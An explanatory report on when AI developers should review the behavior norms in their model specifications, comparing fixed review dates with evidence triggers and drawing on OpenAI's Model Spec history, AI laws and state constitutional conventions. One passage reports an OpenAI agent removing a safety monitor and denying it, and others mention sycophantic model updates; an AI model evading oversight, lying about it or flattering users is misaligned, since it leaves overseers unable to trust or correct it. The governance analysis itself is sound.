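# Fixed Dates or Evidence Triggers: When to Review the Norms an AI System Follows

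## What is being reviewed, and what can set a review off?

Companies that develop AI systems write down how those systems should behave. A chatbot that millions of people consult about their health and families needs a policy on when to refuse, when to warn and whose instructions to follow, and several large developers now publish much of that policy. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) use the term "model specification" for a developer's description of how it intends its models to behave. Each written rule or value in a specification is a behavior norm.

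Behavior norms become outdated as public attitudes shift, people make new moral arguments, or new products turn remote possibilities into everyday events. A developer therefore has to review its norms from time to time, either on dates fixed in advance or when some stated kind of evidence appears. Few writers have compared these two policies for AI. Much of the relevant experience comes from constitutions, bioethics law, medical guidelines and control theory, and only part of it applies to AI.

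### Behavior norms and model specifications

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of October 29, 2026, which the company had reorganized around five values. Under one norm in that version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

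Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) cites its norm that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. A tester can check a transcript against the OpenAI norm fairly easily, but the Anthropic norm requires more judgment. People could also change their minds about what flourishing means even if the text stays the same.

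Microsoft followed with its own rulebook in September 2026, and Frazier regards the policy guidelines for Gemini as Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent. Kembery and colleagues observe that there is little independent guidance on writing such documents.

Norms also differ in who can set them aside. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. No user or outside developer can override a "root" rule. At the other end, context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate suspends the guideline against swearing. This difference matters for reviews because a user can override an outdated default with one sentence of instruction, but has no way around an outdated root rule until the developer reconsiders it.

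### An invented example: imitating the dead

An invented case, with invented figures, illustrates the distinctions. A developer adopts the norm that an assistant may not imitate a dead person for relatives unless that person agreed to it in life. No user can override the norm. When the developer adopts it, 62% of the public supports it. A religious minority, 3% of the population, holds that nobody should imitate the dead at all, even with consent given in life. The 38% who do not support the norm include both people who find it too strict and people who find it too lax.

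This issue has come up in practice. OpenAI stopped its video generator, Sora, from producing disrespectful footage of Martin Luther King Jr. after users had made some. PC Gamer quoted the company's statement that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used, and that estates could make requests to that end. OpenAI gave the family a say, whereas the invented norm leaves the decision with the person who has died.

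### Reviews, revisions, retraining and adherence checks

A review is a formal reconsideration of a norm. It may lead to a revision, which is a change to the norm's text, or leave the norm as it was. Retraining puts a revision into effect in a model. An adherence check tests whether a model follows the current norm.

In the invented case, a committee conducts a review when it hears arguments for and against the consent requirement. If it decides that a spouse's agreement is also enough and changes the wording, it has made a revision. Engineers then train the next model to accept a spouse's agreement. A tester carries out an adherence check by posing as a grieving son with no proof of consent and recording what the assistant does.

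Outsiders can see revisions much more easily than reviews. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18, 2026 revision clarified the company's principles on relationships between assistants and teenagers, removed guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Mowshowitz compared the texts before and after the October revision and found that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from a root rule to a user-level one. A revision can therefore change who may switch off a norm as well as what the norm prescribes. Mowshowitz also found that the "red-line principles", OpenAI's short list of high-level commitments, were unchanged. Outsiders can't tell from the published text whether OpenAI reviewed these principles and kept them or never looked at them.

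Revising a specification does not by itself change the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the desired behavior and leaves open how engineers produce it. OpenAI usually writes the text for a point zero to three months ahead, and training may lag behind. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its models did not yet fully reflect the version it had just published. OpenAI had admitted the same in the previous year's version. A worse possibility, Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, is that a developer under public pressure might change its specification but not its models' behavior.

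Adherence checks are meant to expose that kind of gap. OpenAI runs Model Spec Evals, a suite of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These checks don't test whether the norm itself is sound, so a model might pass every test on imitating the dead while following a norm that most people have come to reject, or fail them all even though the norm is sound.

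Compliance checks and revisions affect each other. When training accidentally teaches behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the text, so a failed check can lead to a revision. Revisions also affect the results of checks. OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement in its compliance scores over time comes from measuring older models against more recent policies.

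### Fixed and changing meaning

Lawyers have long disputed whether the meaning of a constitution can change while its words stay the same. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal for writing and maintaining the constitution of a national AI model, draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's account of this dispute. Originalists hold that a constitution's meaning became fixed at its adoption and binds everyone who comes after. Living constitutionalists hold that constitutional law must respond to new circumstances and values. Beltoft and colleagues warn that a text that is too fluid no longer constrains anyone, while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent the society it is supposed to represent.

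Solum does not treat the positions as mutually exclusive. The original text leaves some outcomes open, and in this "construction zone" interpreters have to fill the gaps. Beltoft and colleagues build a hybrid on that idea, treating commitments grounded in human rights and democratic values as relatively fixed and placing operational rules in a construction zone that citizens and developers revise over time. This stretches the term somewhat, because their Danish proposal allows the words themselves to change, while in Solum's zone only the interpretation develops. They see a comparable division in Claude's constitution, where Anthropic states its broad priorities in the text and leaves its more specific guidelines open because it expects those to change.

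The legal dispute carries over to AI only in part. Countries usually make their constitutions hard to amend, so courts do much of the adapting through interpretation. An AI developer can amend its own document whenever it likes. It does not need a theory of changing meaning to escape an outdated clause, but perhaps nothing obliges it to look at the clause again. Interpretation still matters, because engineers interpret a norm each time they turn it into training data, out of public view. The more their interpretation can change a norm's effect, the less anyone can learn about what has changed from a dated list of revisions.

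### Dates, triggers and combined rules

A calendar rule sets reviews on dates the developer fixes in advance. The developer in the invented case might reconsider its norm every January, whether or not anything has happened. Beltoft and colleagues propose a calendar rule for what they call contested provisions, those still disputed after deliberation. The deliberating body would return to each of them at every scheduled review.

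A trigger rule requires a review when a stated kind of evidence appears. For example, the developer might promise to reopen the norm once public support falls below 50%. That figure is the threshold, the amount of evidence at which the trigger counts as met. A trigger rule also needs a certifier, the person or body that declares that the evidence has reached the threshold. A calendar rule hardly needs one, since anyone can check the date.

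Triggers can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when a trigger is met although nothing relevant has changed. For example, support for the norm might dip to 49% in a poll taken the week after a notorious voice-cloning fraud, then recover. A missed change occurs when something relevant changes but no trigger is met. Many supporters of the norm might come to accept an exception for young children who have lost a parent, yet still answer "support" when a pollster asks about the norm as a whole. One remedy is re-elicitation, which means asking the public again for the values or preferences on which a norm rests. A developer can do this to find out whether a review is due, or as part of a review already under way.

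A combined rule requires a review when a trigger occurs or on a latest date, called the backstop date, whichever comes first. In the invented case, the developer might review the norm when support falls below 50%, and no later than two years after the last review.

What can count as a trigger? Three candidates bear directly on the values behind a norm:

- An opinion shift is a measured change in what the public, or some part of it, thinks. The fall from 62% to below 50% would be one.
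- A petition is a request for a review from some required number of people. Members of the religious minority might organize one.
- A new moral argument is a reason for or against the norm that the developer did not weigh when it adopted the norm. Someone might point out that the dead person knew other people's secrets, and that those people never agreed to anything.

Incidents and new capabilities set off many reviews in practice. The King videos were an incident, and a new capability might be a voice model that needs only a few seconds of an old answering-machine message, which would let any family imitate a relative's voice. OpenAI names four recurring inputs behind its updates: public issues and feedback, problems that staff find internally, changes in its other policies, and new capabilities and products. Its example of the last is the rules it added for autonomous agents and for users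 under 18. It sets no threshold for any of these inputs and does not promise a review when one appears. A developer that responds to events in this way has good reasons to reopen a norm, but it has not committed itself to a trigger rule.

### Noticing, deciding and implementing

Some time always passes between a change in the world and a change in the model. It has three parts:

*total delay = noticing + deciding + implementing*

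Noticing runs from the change to the opening of a review, including any time when a developer's staff know that opinion has moved but wait for the scheduled date. Deciding runs from the opening of the review to its outcome. Implementing runs from a revision to the release of a model that follows it.

The choice between dates and triggers mainly affects how long it takes to notice a relevant change. Suppose that a developer reviews a norm once a year and that relevant changes are equally likely at any time. The wait for the next review is then six months on average and twelve at worst. Add two months for deciding and three for implementing, the upper end of OpenAI's range, and the average total is eleven months. A trigger that reaches its threshold one month after the change would reduce the total to six, but if the evidence never reaches the threshold, no review happens. The other figures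 are invented, but whatever the figures, neither more frequent dates nor more sensitive triggers can bring the total below the time for deciding and implementing, which is five months here.

Developers can sometimes implement a change faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model at run time, because this requires no retraining. As an example of how powerful such an edit can be, Chan recalls that an unauthorized change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025.

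The timing rule also has some effect on the other delays. With a known date, staff can collect evidence beforehand and schedule the review to fit the next training run. A trigger can occur at any time, perhaps just after a training run has begun, and several at once can form a queue. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, a committee with limited capacity built up a backlog even when every participant was honest.

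### Who can keep a question closed

Whoever decides when a norm is reviewed can also prevent a review, and so keep the norm without ever defending it. A committee that reviews a norm and keeps it has to reach a conclusion and usually has to give reasons, but neither is required if the committee never meets. Developers currently have this control. Frazier describes AI systems as reflecting the preferences of a handful of employees, who work through "internal, opaque, and unsettled processes".

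Small minorities have the most to lose from this arrangement. A large group can affect polls, sales and press coverage. In the invented case, the religious minority could change its mind entirely, in either direction, and the national figure would move by three points at most, which would not set off a trigger set at 50% support. A calendar rule gives the minority a date on which the developer must reconsider the norm, and the minority doesn't need anyone's permission, although it may well lose the argument every time. A petition could open a review sooner if 3% of the population could supply enough signatures.

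Choosing a timing rule therefore means choosing among values. Beltoft and colleagues argue that, in revision generally, whoever designs the procedure decides what triggers a revision before any participant has had a say. They also propose writing minority formulations into the constitution, next to the primary text and with the same standing. Reviewers then have a ready-made alternative to consider at the next review. If the same group's position loses in version after version, an auditor can use the record to ask whether someone has captured the process.

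But easy reopening does not always favor minorities. Some norms protect a small group against a majority that would rather drop those norms, and that group has reason to want few reviews and high thresholds. The religious minority is in this position to some extent. It thinks the consent requirement is too weak, but if the requirement were abolished after a review, relatives could have anyone imitated, including the minority's own dead.

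## When do AI developers and AI laws review behavior norms now?

OpenAI published eight versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and October 2026, six weeks to nine months apart, without committing to a date for the next one. The fixed review dates that do exist in AI governance mostly apply to companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and they affect behavior norms only indirectly.

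### OpenAI's eight versions

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the release of the first version on May 8, 2024. At that point OpenAI had not yet implemented the document in its models. The dates since then show no regular rhythm:

| Version of the Model Spec | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | – |
| February 12, 2025 | 280 |
| April 11, 2025 | 58 |
| September 12, 2025 | 154 |
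| October 27, 2025 | 45 |
| December 18, 2025 | 52 |
| August 18, 2026 | 243 |
| October 29, 2026 | 72 |

The average gap between versions is 129 days, but the median is 72 because two long pauses raise the average. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of OpenAI's announcements, lists no further version up to November 24, 2026.

If OpenAI had promised to revisit the document within six months of each version, the deadline would have passed twice without a published revision, in November 2024 and June 2026. During the second gap, the company released several new models, including GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Staff may have reviewed norms in those months and decided to keep them, but such reviews leave no public record.

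The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much the norms changed. The October 2026 version reorganized the whole document, but Mowshowitz judged it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The December 2025 version mainly added one section, but that section set new limits for every user aged 13 to 17. Individual norms also have their own histories. For example, OpenAI added its principle on controlling side effects in September 2025 and lowered its level of authority thirteen months later, with three versions in between.

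OpenAI's descriptions of its changes can make them look smaller than they are. The company described the October 2026 deletions as retiring detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that they included two whole sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. A reader who relied on the company's summary might not have checked the deletions.

### What led to the revisions

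New products account for some of the changes. OpenAI linked the September 2025 version to ChatGPT Agent, which it had launched in July to carry out tasks on users' behalf. Under the new principles, a model should act only within limits that the user has accepted and should prefer actions that it can reverse. OpenAI published these principles about eight weeks after people began using the agent.

On mental health, OpenAI began changing the model before it changed the Model Spec. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. On October 27, it extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a root-level section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The December 2025 rules for teenagers seem to have followed a similar order, since OpenAI said they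 codified principles that already shaped its products for teens. The company returned to the subject in August 2026.

In such cases, a revision partly records decisions the company has already made. Fixed dates would guarantee regular reviews of the Model Spec, but a product team could still change a model's behavior between reviews and leave the reviewers to approve the change afterwards.

OpenAI responded differently to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In late April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Reducing sycophancy was already one of OpenAI's aims, according to the headline of The Decoder's article on the 63-page February version of the Model Spec, *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*. The model had failed to follow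 an existing norm, so OpenAI repaired the model. Its notes on the next version of the Model Spec, in September, do not mention the episode.

In October 2026 OpenAI again addressed sycophancy in its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they would probably like to hear it. On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT for free users and others to reduce overly flattering language.

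OpenAI's stated reason for the October 2026 version was that its models "take more consequential actions in the world", and Newsroom America's summary of the announcement mentions no incident. Constantin, a reporter, connected the new version with OpenAI's disclosure one week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The new version does include a section on supporting human oversight, and according to Mowshowitz it requires the model to support correction and shutdown and to flag any sign of compromised oversight. But a week is very little time to reorganize the entire document and get it approved. If the incident influenced the text, it was probably through earlier internal reports of similar behavior.

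Public consultation has played a smaller part. Before the February 2025 version, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that early findings directly informed some changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The September 2025 version included several further improvements based on Collective Alignment, OpenAI's process for collecting public input. These consultations are the closest the Model Spec has come to re-elicitation. OpenAI chose when to hold them and has not tied them to a date or to a measured change in opinion.

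### Four inputs and no deadline

The record fits the four inputs that OpenAI named in March 2026 fairly well, though the company describes two of them more narrowly than their labels suggest. "Public issues" are confusions, edge cases and failures in the document's language or a model's behavior. "Internal issues" are patterns that staff find during development and testing, such as a sentence that two reasonable readers would apply differently.

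Public values can change without producing any of these. In the invented case of imitating the dead, support for the consent requirement might fall from 62% to 49% while the norm remained clear and the model always followed it, so staff would have nothing to fix. They would have to learn of the shift through feedback, and someone would have to decide that it mattered. OpenAI says the Model Spec has evolved as the company learned about users' preferences and needs, so it evidently considers such information, though without a threshold.

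In June 2025, OpenAI used something close to an evidence trigger when it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI could act quickly because software could count the flags and engineers could restore the earlier version. There is no comparable automatic count of people who have changed their minds about a norm.

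Even when OpenAI knows that guidance is outdated, it may take months to remove it. In the March 2026 post, it cited a rule that earlier models should show their work before answering problems that require calculation, and explained that newer models learn to do this in training. In August it removed outdated guidance for older models. If that included this rule, nearly five months passed between the public explanation and the removal. The delay probably harmed nobody, but readers of the document could not tell which parts OpenAI still considered necessary.

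Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from across its departments approves the final text. One of the company's criteria for a good specification is that it can evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target". This is a reasonable argument against revising the norms too often, since outside developers build products on them and users need to know what to expect. OpenAI could still review the norms often, because a review doesn't have to change the text.

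None of this sets a deadline. In February 2025 OpenAI said it planned to "regularly publish" new versions in a public repository, but it gave no interval and said it would no longer write a blog post for every update. In October 2026 it promised to keep improving the document as it learned from research, use and feedback. Constantin reported that it also asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. People can respond, but no number of objections obliges the company to reconsider any part of the document.

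### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also expects to change its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, but the document sets no dates for doing so. Anthropic wrote that it "is likely to change in important ways in the future" and that the company intends to revise it as circumstances develop and its understanding improves. Anthropic also committed to working with Claude to update the norms it trains the model on, and to seeking Claude's feedback. OpenAI's list of inputs does not mention feedback from the model as a source of arguments, but Anthropic still decides when to ask for it and what to do with it.

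The January document replaced a much shorter list of principles that Anthropic had published 32 months earlier, in May 2023. OpenAI's longest gap was about nine months. Anthropic may have revised its norms in the meantime, since it released several generations of Claude and could change their training without publishing a new constitution, so the publication dates are a poor guide to when its norms changed.

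There is less evidence of how other developers review their norms. Microsoft's rulebook, from September 2026, is too recent to show any pattern of revision. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, in response to an unauthorized edit that made the chatbot bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders date some changes, but it did not create a schedule for reviewing them.

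Kembery and colleagues published independent guidance on writing and implementing model specifications on November 9, 2026, two and a half years after OpenAI published its first specification. They identified eight open problems and made recommendations to governments and civil society as well as to companies. By then, developers had already settled into their own ways of revising their specifications.

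### Laws and frameworks with dates

Lawmakers and safety teams have been more willing to set review dates, though usually for risk frameworks rather than behavior norms. A risk framework describes how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and what safeguards it applies. Changes to it can still affect behavior norms. OpenAI says the Model Spec has to reflect changes in its higher-level constraints or commitments, so a compulsory review of a risk framework could lead to a revision of the Model Spec a few months later.

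The clearest combined rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security must assess their risk framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy has been or will be "materially undermined", "whichever is sooner". The Code gives examples of such grounds:

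- The developer is going to change how it builds models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

The developer initially decides whether it has reasonable grounds, though the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the regulator to a risk. All the examples concern danger, so a developer could learn that most Europeans had come to reject one of its norms and still have no ground under this clause for an early assessment.

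The Code also addresses model specifications in its rules for the report that a signatory gives the EU's AI Office about a model. In that report, the signatory must describe how it intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow and the subjects on which it should refuse. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. These updates give the regulator a reasonably current account of the norms, but the duty does not require the developer to ask whether the norms are still the right ones. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate review of the Code itself "as appropriate", in particular as technical standards emerge.

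Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend two lists, one of high-risk uses of AI and one of prohibited practices, and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. Of these rules, the list of prohibited practices is the closest to behavior norms. It covers, for example, AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. But the list sets outer limits for everyone who sells or uses AI in the EU. Most of a model specification, such as when an assistant should volunteer a warning or take sides, concerns behavior well within those limits, so the Commission's yearly assessment does not cover it.

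California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks for catastrophic risk "at least once per year" and update them as appropriate. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each framework must explain how the developer will revisit it, including "any criteria that trigger updates", but the law lets developers choose those criteria. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This 30-day rule does not require an explanation when a yearly review leads to no changes.

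Anthropic has changed how it uses triggers and dates in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk framework. The first version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with gains in efficiency. It also required tests every three months, because later fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold and extended the interval to six months. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

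The fourfold threshold had a great advantage over any trigger available for values, because engineers know roughly how much computing power they have used, and more of it usually makes a model more capable. Tests can also partly show whether a risk framework's safeguards still work, but no such test settles whether a spouse's agreement should be enough to let an assistant imitate someone who has died. Experience with these rules therefore applies only partly to behavior norms. It shows that large developers can manage a yearly review and a duty to act sooner, but it offers no tested way to recognize that a norm is no longer justified.

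### What outsiders can check

A promise to review norms is worth more if outsiders can see whether the developer kept it and what changed as a result. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well outsiders can follow changes to the models themselves. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behavior but has no matching public disclosure. The developer may have retrained the model, edited the system prompt, adjusted a safety filter or sent users' questions to a different model under the same name.

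Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosting services that run models for customers. Their scorecard for the model companies has 29 questions on topics such as version labels, public change logs and the link between safety tests and the model in use. One rater scored the public documents and the standard interface programmers use to reach each model, using archived pages from one, three, six and twelve months earlier when necessary. A co-author then audited whether the more than 270 evidence entries justified the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

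The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, though Cohere earned a slightly higher percentage because two of the questions did not apply to it. Anthropic scored 20, Google 18 and Meta, in last place, 8. The hosting services were scored on a separate set of four criteria. Six met three of them and Fireworks AI met two.

All nine companies use dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But only two publish a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let outsiders confirm that the model now answering users was the one described in the published safety documents.

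The study measured disclosure, so it cannot show how often companies make silent changes. Individual scores may also contain errors because there was only one rater and the study focused on public documents, but those errors could hardly explain why no company passed the central test. Models and norms also have separate versions. OpenAI keeps dated copies of the Model Spec, so anyone can compare two texts as Mowshowitz did. But an outsider cannot take a particular answer from ChatGPT and establish which model produced it and which text that model's training reflected.

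Some changes to a model come to light only after they take effect. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at certain settings and unintentionally reduced it at another. It restored that setting and explained the mistake in a note dated February 4. Thinking time is not a behavior norm, but a mistaken edit to the instructions that implement a norm could also go unnoticed. The developer's next review would then examine a written norm that the model no longer followed.

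To deal with this, Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers that would require a developer to disclose or re-evaluate a change when a model's capabilities shift, its behavior drifts or the developer replaces a component of the system. They point out that existing rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. Under their triggers, the public would learn that a system had changed. The triggers would not start a review of the norms behind the system, although evidence of drift might give critics a reason to ask for one.

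Outsiders could look for changes by testing the models repeatedly, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that could deter them by restricting benchmarking or prohibiting certain competitive uses. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who run such tests in the public interest.

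## What does a fixed schedule secure, and where has it failed?

Outsiders who test a model may discover that its behavior has changed, but they can't make the developer reconsider the norm behind it. A rule that sets review dates in advance is the simplest way to require the developer to do so. American states, the French Parliament and American regulators have worked under such rules for decades and have often missed their dates. Anyone who wants an AI developer to commit to fixed review dates can learn from why they missed them.

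### The argument for dates

Under a calendar rule, nobody in power has to agree that a review is due. This matters because the people who would otherwise have to agree often have something to lose. In *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums*, Snider (2026) argues that state legislators have a conflict of interest when they design their own powers. If a constitution fixes the date of a vote on reform, legislators no longer choose whether to hold it. An AI developer may be just as reluctant to reopen a norm that saves it money.

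But someone still has to do the work when the date arrives. Benjamin's *The mandatory constitutional convention question referendum* describes how state legislatures have blocked constitutional conventions by doing nothing. Some never put the convention question on the ballot. Others declined to authorize preparatory work, then argued that a convention without preparation would be too risky.

A known date also gives people time to prepare. Before Michigan's convention vote in November 2026, the Citizens Research Council published 15 papers as *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026), and its readers already knew that if voters said no, the question would return in 2042. In the invented case of imitating the dead, researchers could interview bereaved families in the months before the January review. But a known date also helps lobbyists prepare, and it may fall at a bad time, such as a month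 before the results of an important study.

A missed date is easy to spot, and in some legal systems people can sue over it. If a developer promises only to review its norms "as appropriate", nobody can prove that it missed a review. But meeting a deadline only shows that the review took place. A committee could meet a January deadline by reopening 200 norms on the last day of the month and keeping them all in one afternoon.

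A fixed date also lets small groups, such as the religious minority in the invented case, be heard without first winning over a majority. This helps only if the reviewers consider every norm and answer the submissions they receive, which a date alone does not guarantee.

### Fourteen states and the convention question

Fourteen American states must ask their voters at regular intervals whether to hold a constitutional convention, an assembly, usually elected, that proposes changes to a constitution for voters to accept or reject. According to Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question*, Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island ask every 10 years, Michigan every 16, and the other eight every 20.

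The 20-year interval goes back to Thomas Jefferson. He wrote in 1816 that each generation has a right to choose its own form of government, and that the constitution should provide a "solemn opportunity" to do so every nineteen or twenty years. He took the number from mortality tables, which implied that most living adults would die within about nineteen years. An AI norm can become outdated long before the people who accepted it have died, so Jefferson's argument for a fixed date applies to AI better than his interval does.

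Benjamin gives two other reasons for these votes. The first is that they let people change their institutions without relying on officeholders who benefit from the existing ones. The second, more conservative reason is that a regular vote tests whether reform has public support and gives political energy an outlet. People who favor regular votes for the second reason expect most of them to confirm the status quo.

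The date guarantees only a vote on whether to hold a convention. Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, recounts that a few early constitutions required the convention itself. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 required one after seven years. Georgia's constitution of 1789 required one in 1795, and the delegates to that convention scheduled another for 1798. All three conventions took place.

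For nearly a century, Vermont instead convened a "council of censors" every seven years, with the power to call a constitutional convention. These councils called ten conventions between 1786 and 1870. An AI developer could more easily set up a small body like this, which meets on schedule and can open a full revision, than organize a public vote.

Where voters decided whether to hold a constitutional convention, they became less willing to agree to one. Benjamin reports 72 automatic votes between the country's founding and 1969, of which 20 (28%) led to conventions. Eleven of the 20 were in New Hampshire, which until 1964 had no other way to amend its constitution. In the three decades after 1970, another 25 votes led to only four conventions (16%).

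Rhode Island held the last full convention, in 1986. In 1984, 53.8% of voters had approved it, according to concon.info, a website that tracks these votes. The convention sent 14 amendments to the ballot, as Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral* notes. Support for another convention fell to 40.6% in 1994 and rose to 48.0% in 2004, and voters rejected one again in 2014 and 2024.

Voters in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire also rejected a constitutional convention in 2022, and Michigan's did so on November 3, 2026, as Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026) reported. The concon.info list of votes since 2010 marks only one approval, in the US Virgin Islands, a territory still trying to adopt its own first constitution.

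### Failure or consent?

Four decades without a convention could mean that people are content with their constitutions or that the procedure no longer works, and there is evidence for both.

Oklahoma provides the best evidence that voters consent to a fixed schedule. They rejected a convention in 1926, 1950 and 1970, each time by more than two to one. Yet when legislators asked them in 1994 to abolish the recurring question of whether to hold one, 52% voted to keep it. concon.info's *Oklahoma Constitutional Conventions* lists a September 2026 newspaper survey whose headline reports that Oklahomans wanted the vote but would vote no. The respondents may not have been representative, but it is consistent to want a vote on a convention and still oppose holding one.

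Voters can also reject a convention and still want change. Benjamin found that six of the fourteen states let citizens propose constitutional amendments by petition, a more targeted method than a convention. Michigan's voters amended their constitution in 2022 to protect access to abortion. House (2026) reported in *Michigan elections* that opponents of a convention warned it might overturn that amendment.

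Fear of what a convention might change is common. Dinan notes that voters worry about opening a "Pandora's box", and that organized groups fear losing provisions they already have. In New York and eight of the other states, nobody can limit a convention's agenda in advance, so a person who wants to change several clauses may still vote against holding one in order to protect another clause.

One argument that fixed schedules have failed is that few people answer the question. In New York in 1997, nearly every daily newspaper in the state supported a convention, but only about 929,000 people voted for one. Another 1.58 million voted against, and 1.69 million went to the polls and left the question blank, so only 38% of those who turned out voted against a convention. The blank answers aren't evidence of support for reform or of satisfaction with the constitution.

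Campaign spending has also been very unequal. In Alaska in 2022, according to Snider, opponents of a convention outspent supporters by almost 80 to 1. In Michigan, a coalition of business, labor and issue groups spent nearly $3 million against the 2026 proposal. Snider argues that such groups are defending the influence they have built up with legislators. He campaigns for conventions himself, and his account of opponents' motives is partly conjecture. But even if every opponent were sincere, unequal spending would be a problem, because voters who hear mostly one side can't weigh the question well.

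Some votes in favor of holding a constitutional convention never led to one. *Survey of the Fourteen States with Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (Snider, 2014) lists Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 1930, 1950 and 2010, where most people who answered the question voted yes but the state required a larger majority. In Hawaii, courts held that supporters needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so leaving the question blank had the same effect as voting no. Iowa's voters approved a convention in the early 1920s, but the legislature refused to pass the law needed to hold it.

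On balance, the no votes seem to show only that voters think the state shouldn't put its whole constitution at risk at once. They are poor evidence of what voters think about any particular clause. A developer that reviews its norms one by one doesn't ask anyone to take that risk, so the long run of no votes is a weak reason to expect that scheduled reviews of AI norms would change nothing.

### Oklahoma's missing votes

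Thirteen of the fourteen states have kept holding the vote. Oklahoma has not held one since 1970, although its constitution requires the question "at least once in every twenty years" (Oklahoma Senate, 2022). The state held its second vote 24 years after the first, four years late, and later missed the 1990 and 2010 deadlines.

Even if Oklahoma's legislators dislike conventions, that doesn't explain why only Oklahoma stopped, because legislators elsewhere dislike them too. Snider (2026), in *Lawmakers have ignored an Oklahoma constitutional edict for years*, reports that Oklahoma's legislators often blame deadlock between the two chambers. He rejects this excuse because a determined ruling party can usually pass what it wants.

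The wording of the duty offers a better explanation. Snider's survey put Oklahoma's section on conventions at 112 words, compared with an average of 381. Alaska and Hawaii instruct the lieutenant governor to act, and four other states name the secretary of state. According to Ballotpedia, Oklahoma is the only one of the fourteen states where neither the constitution nor a statute explicitly makes anyone responsible. The legal scholar Michael Smith also finds the clause abstract and lacking in detail, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Oklahoma's Mandatory Constitutional Convention Referendum* (2026). The contrast with the other thirteen states supports this explanation, although one state is weak evidence for a general rule.

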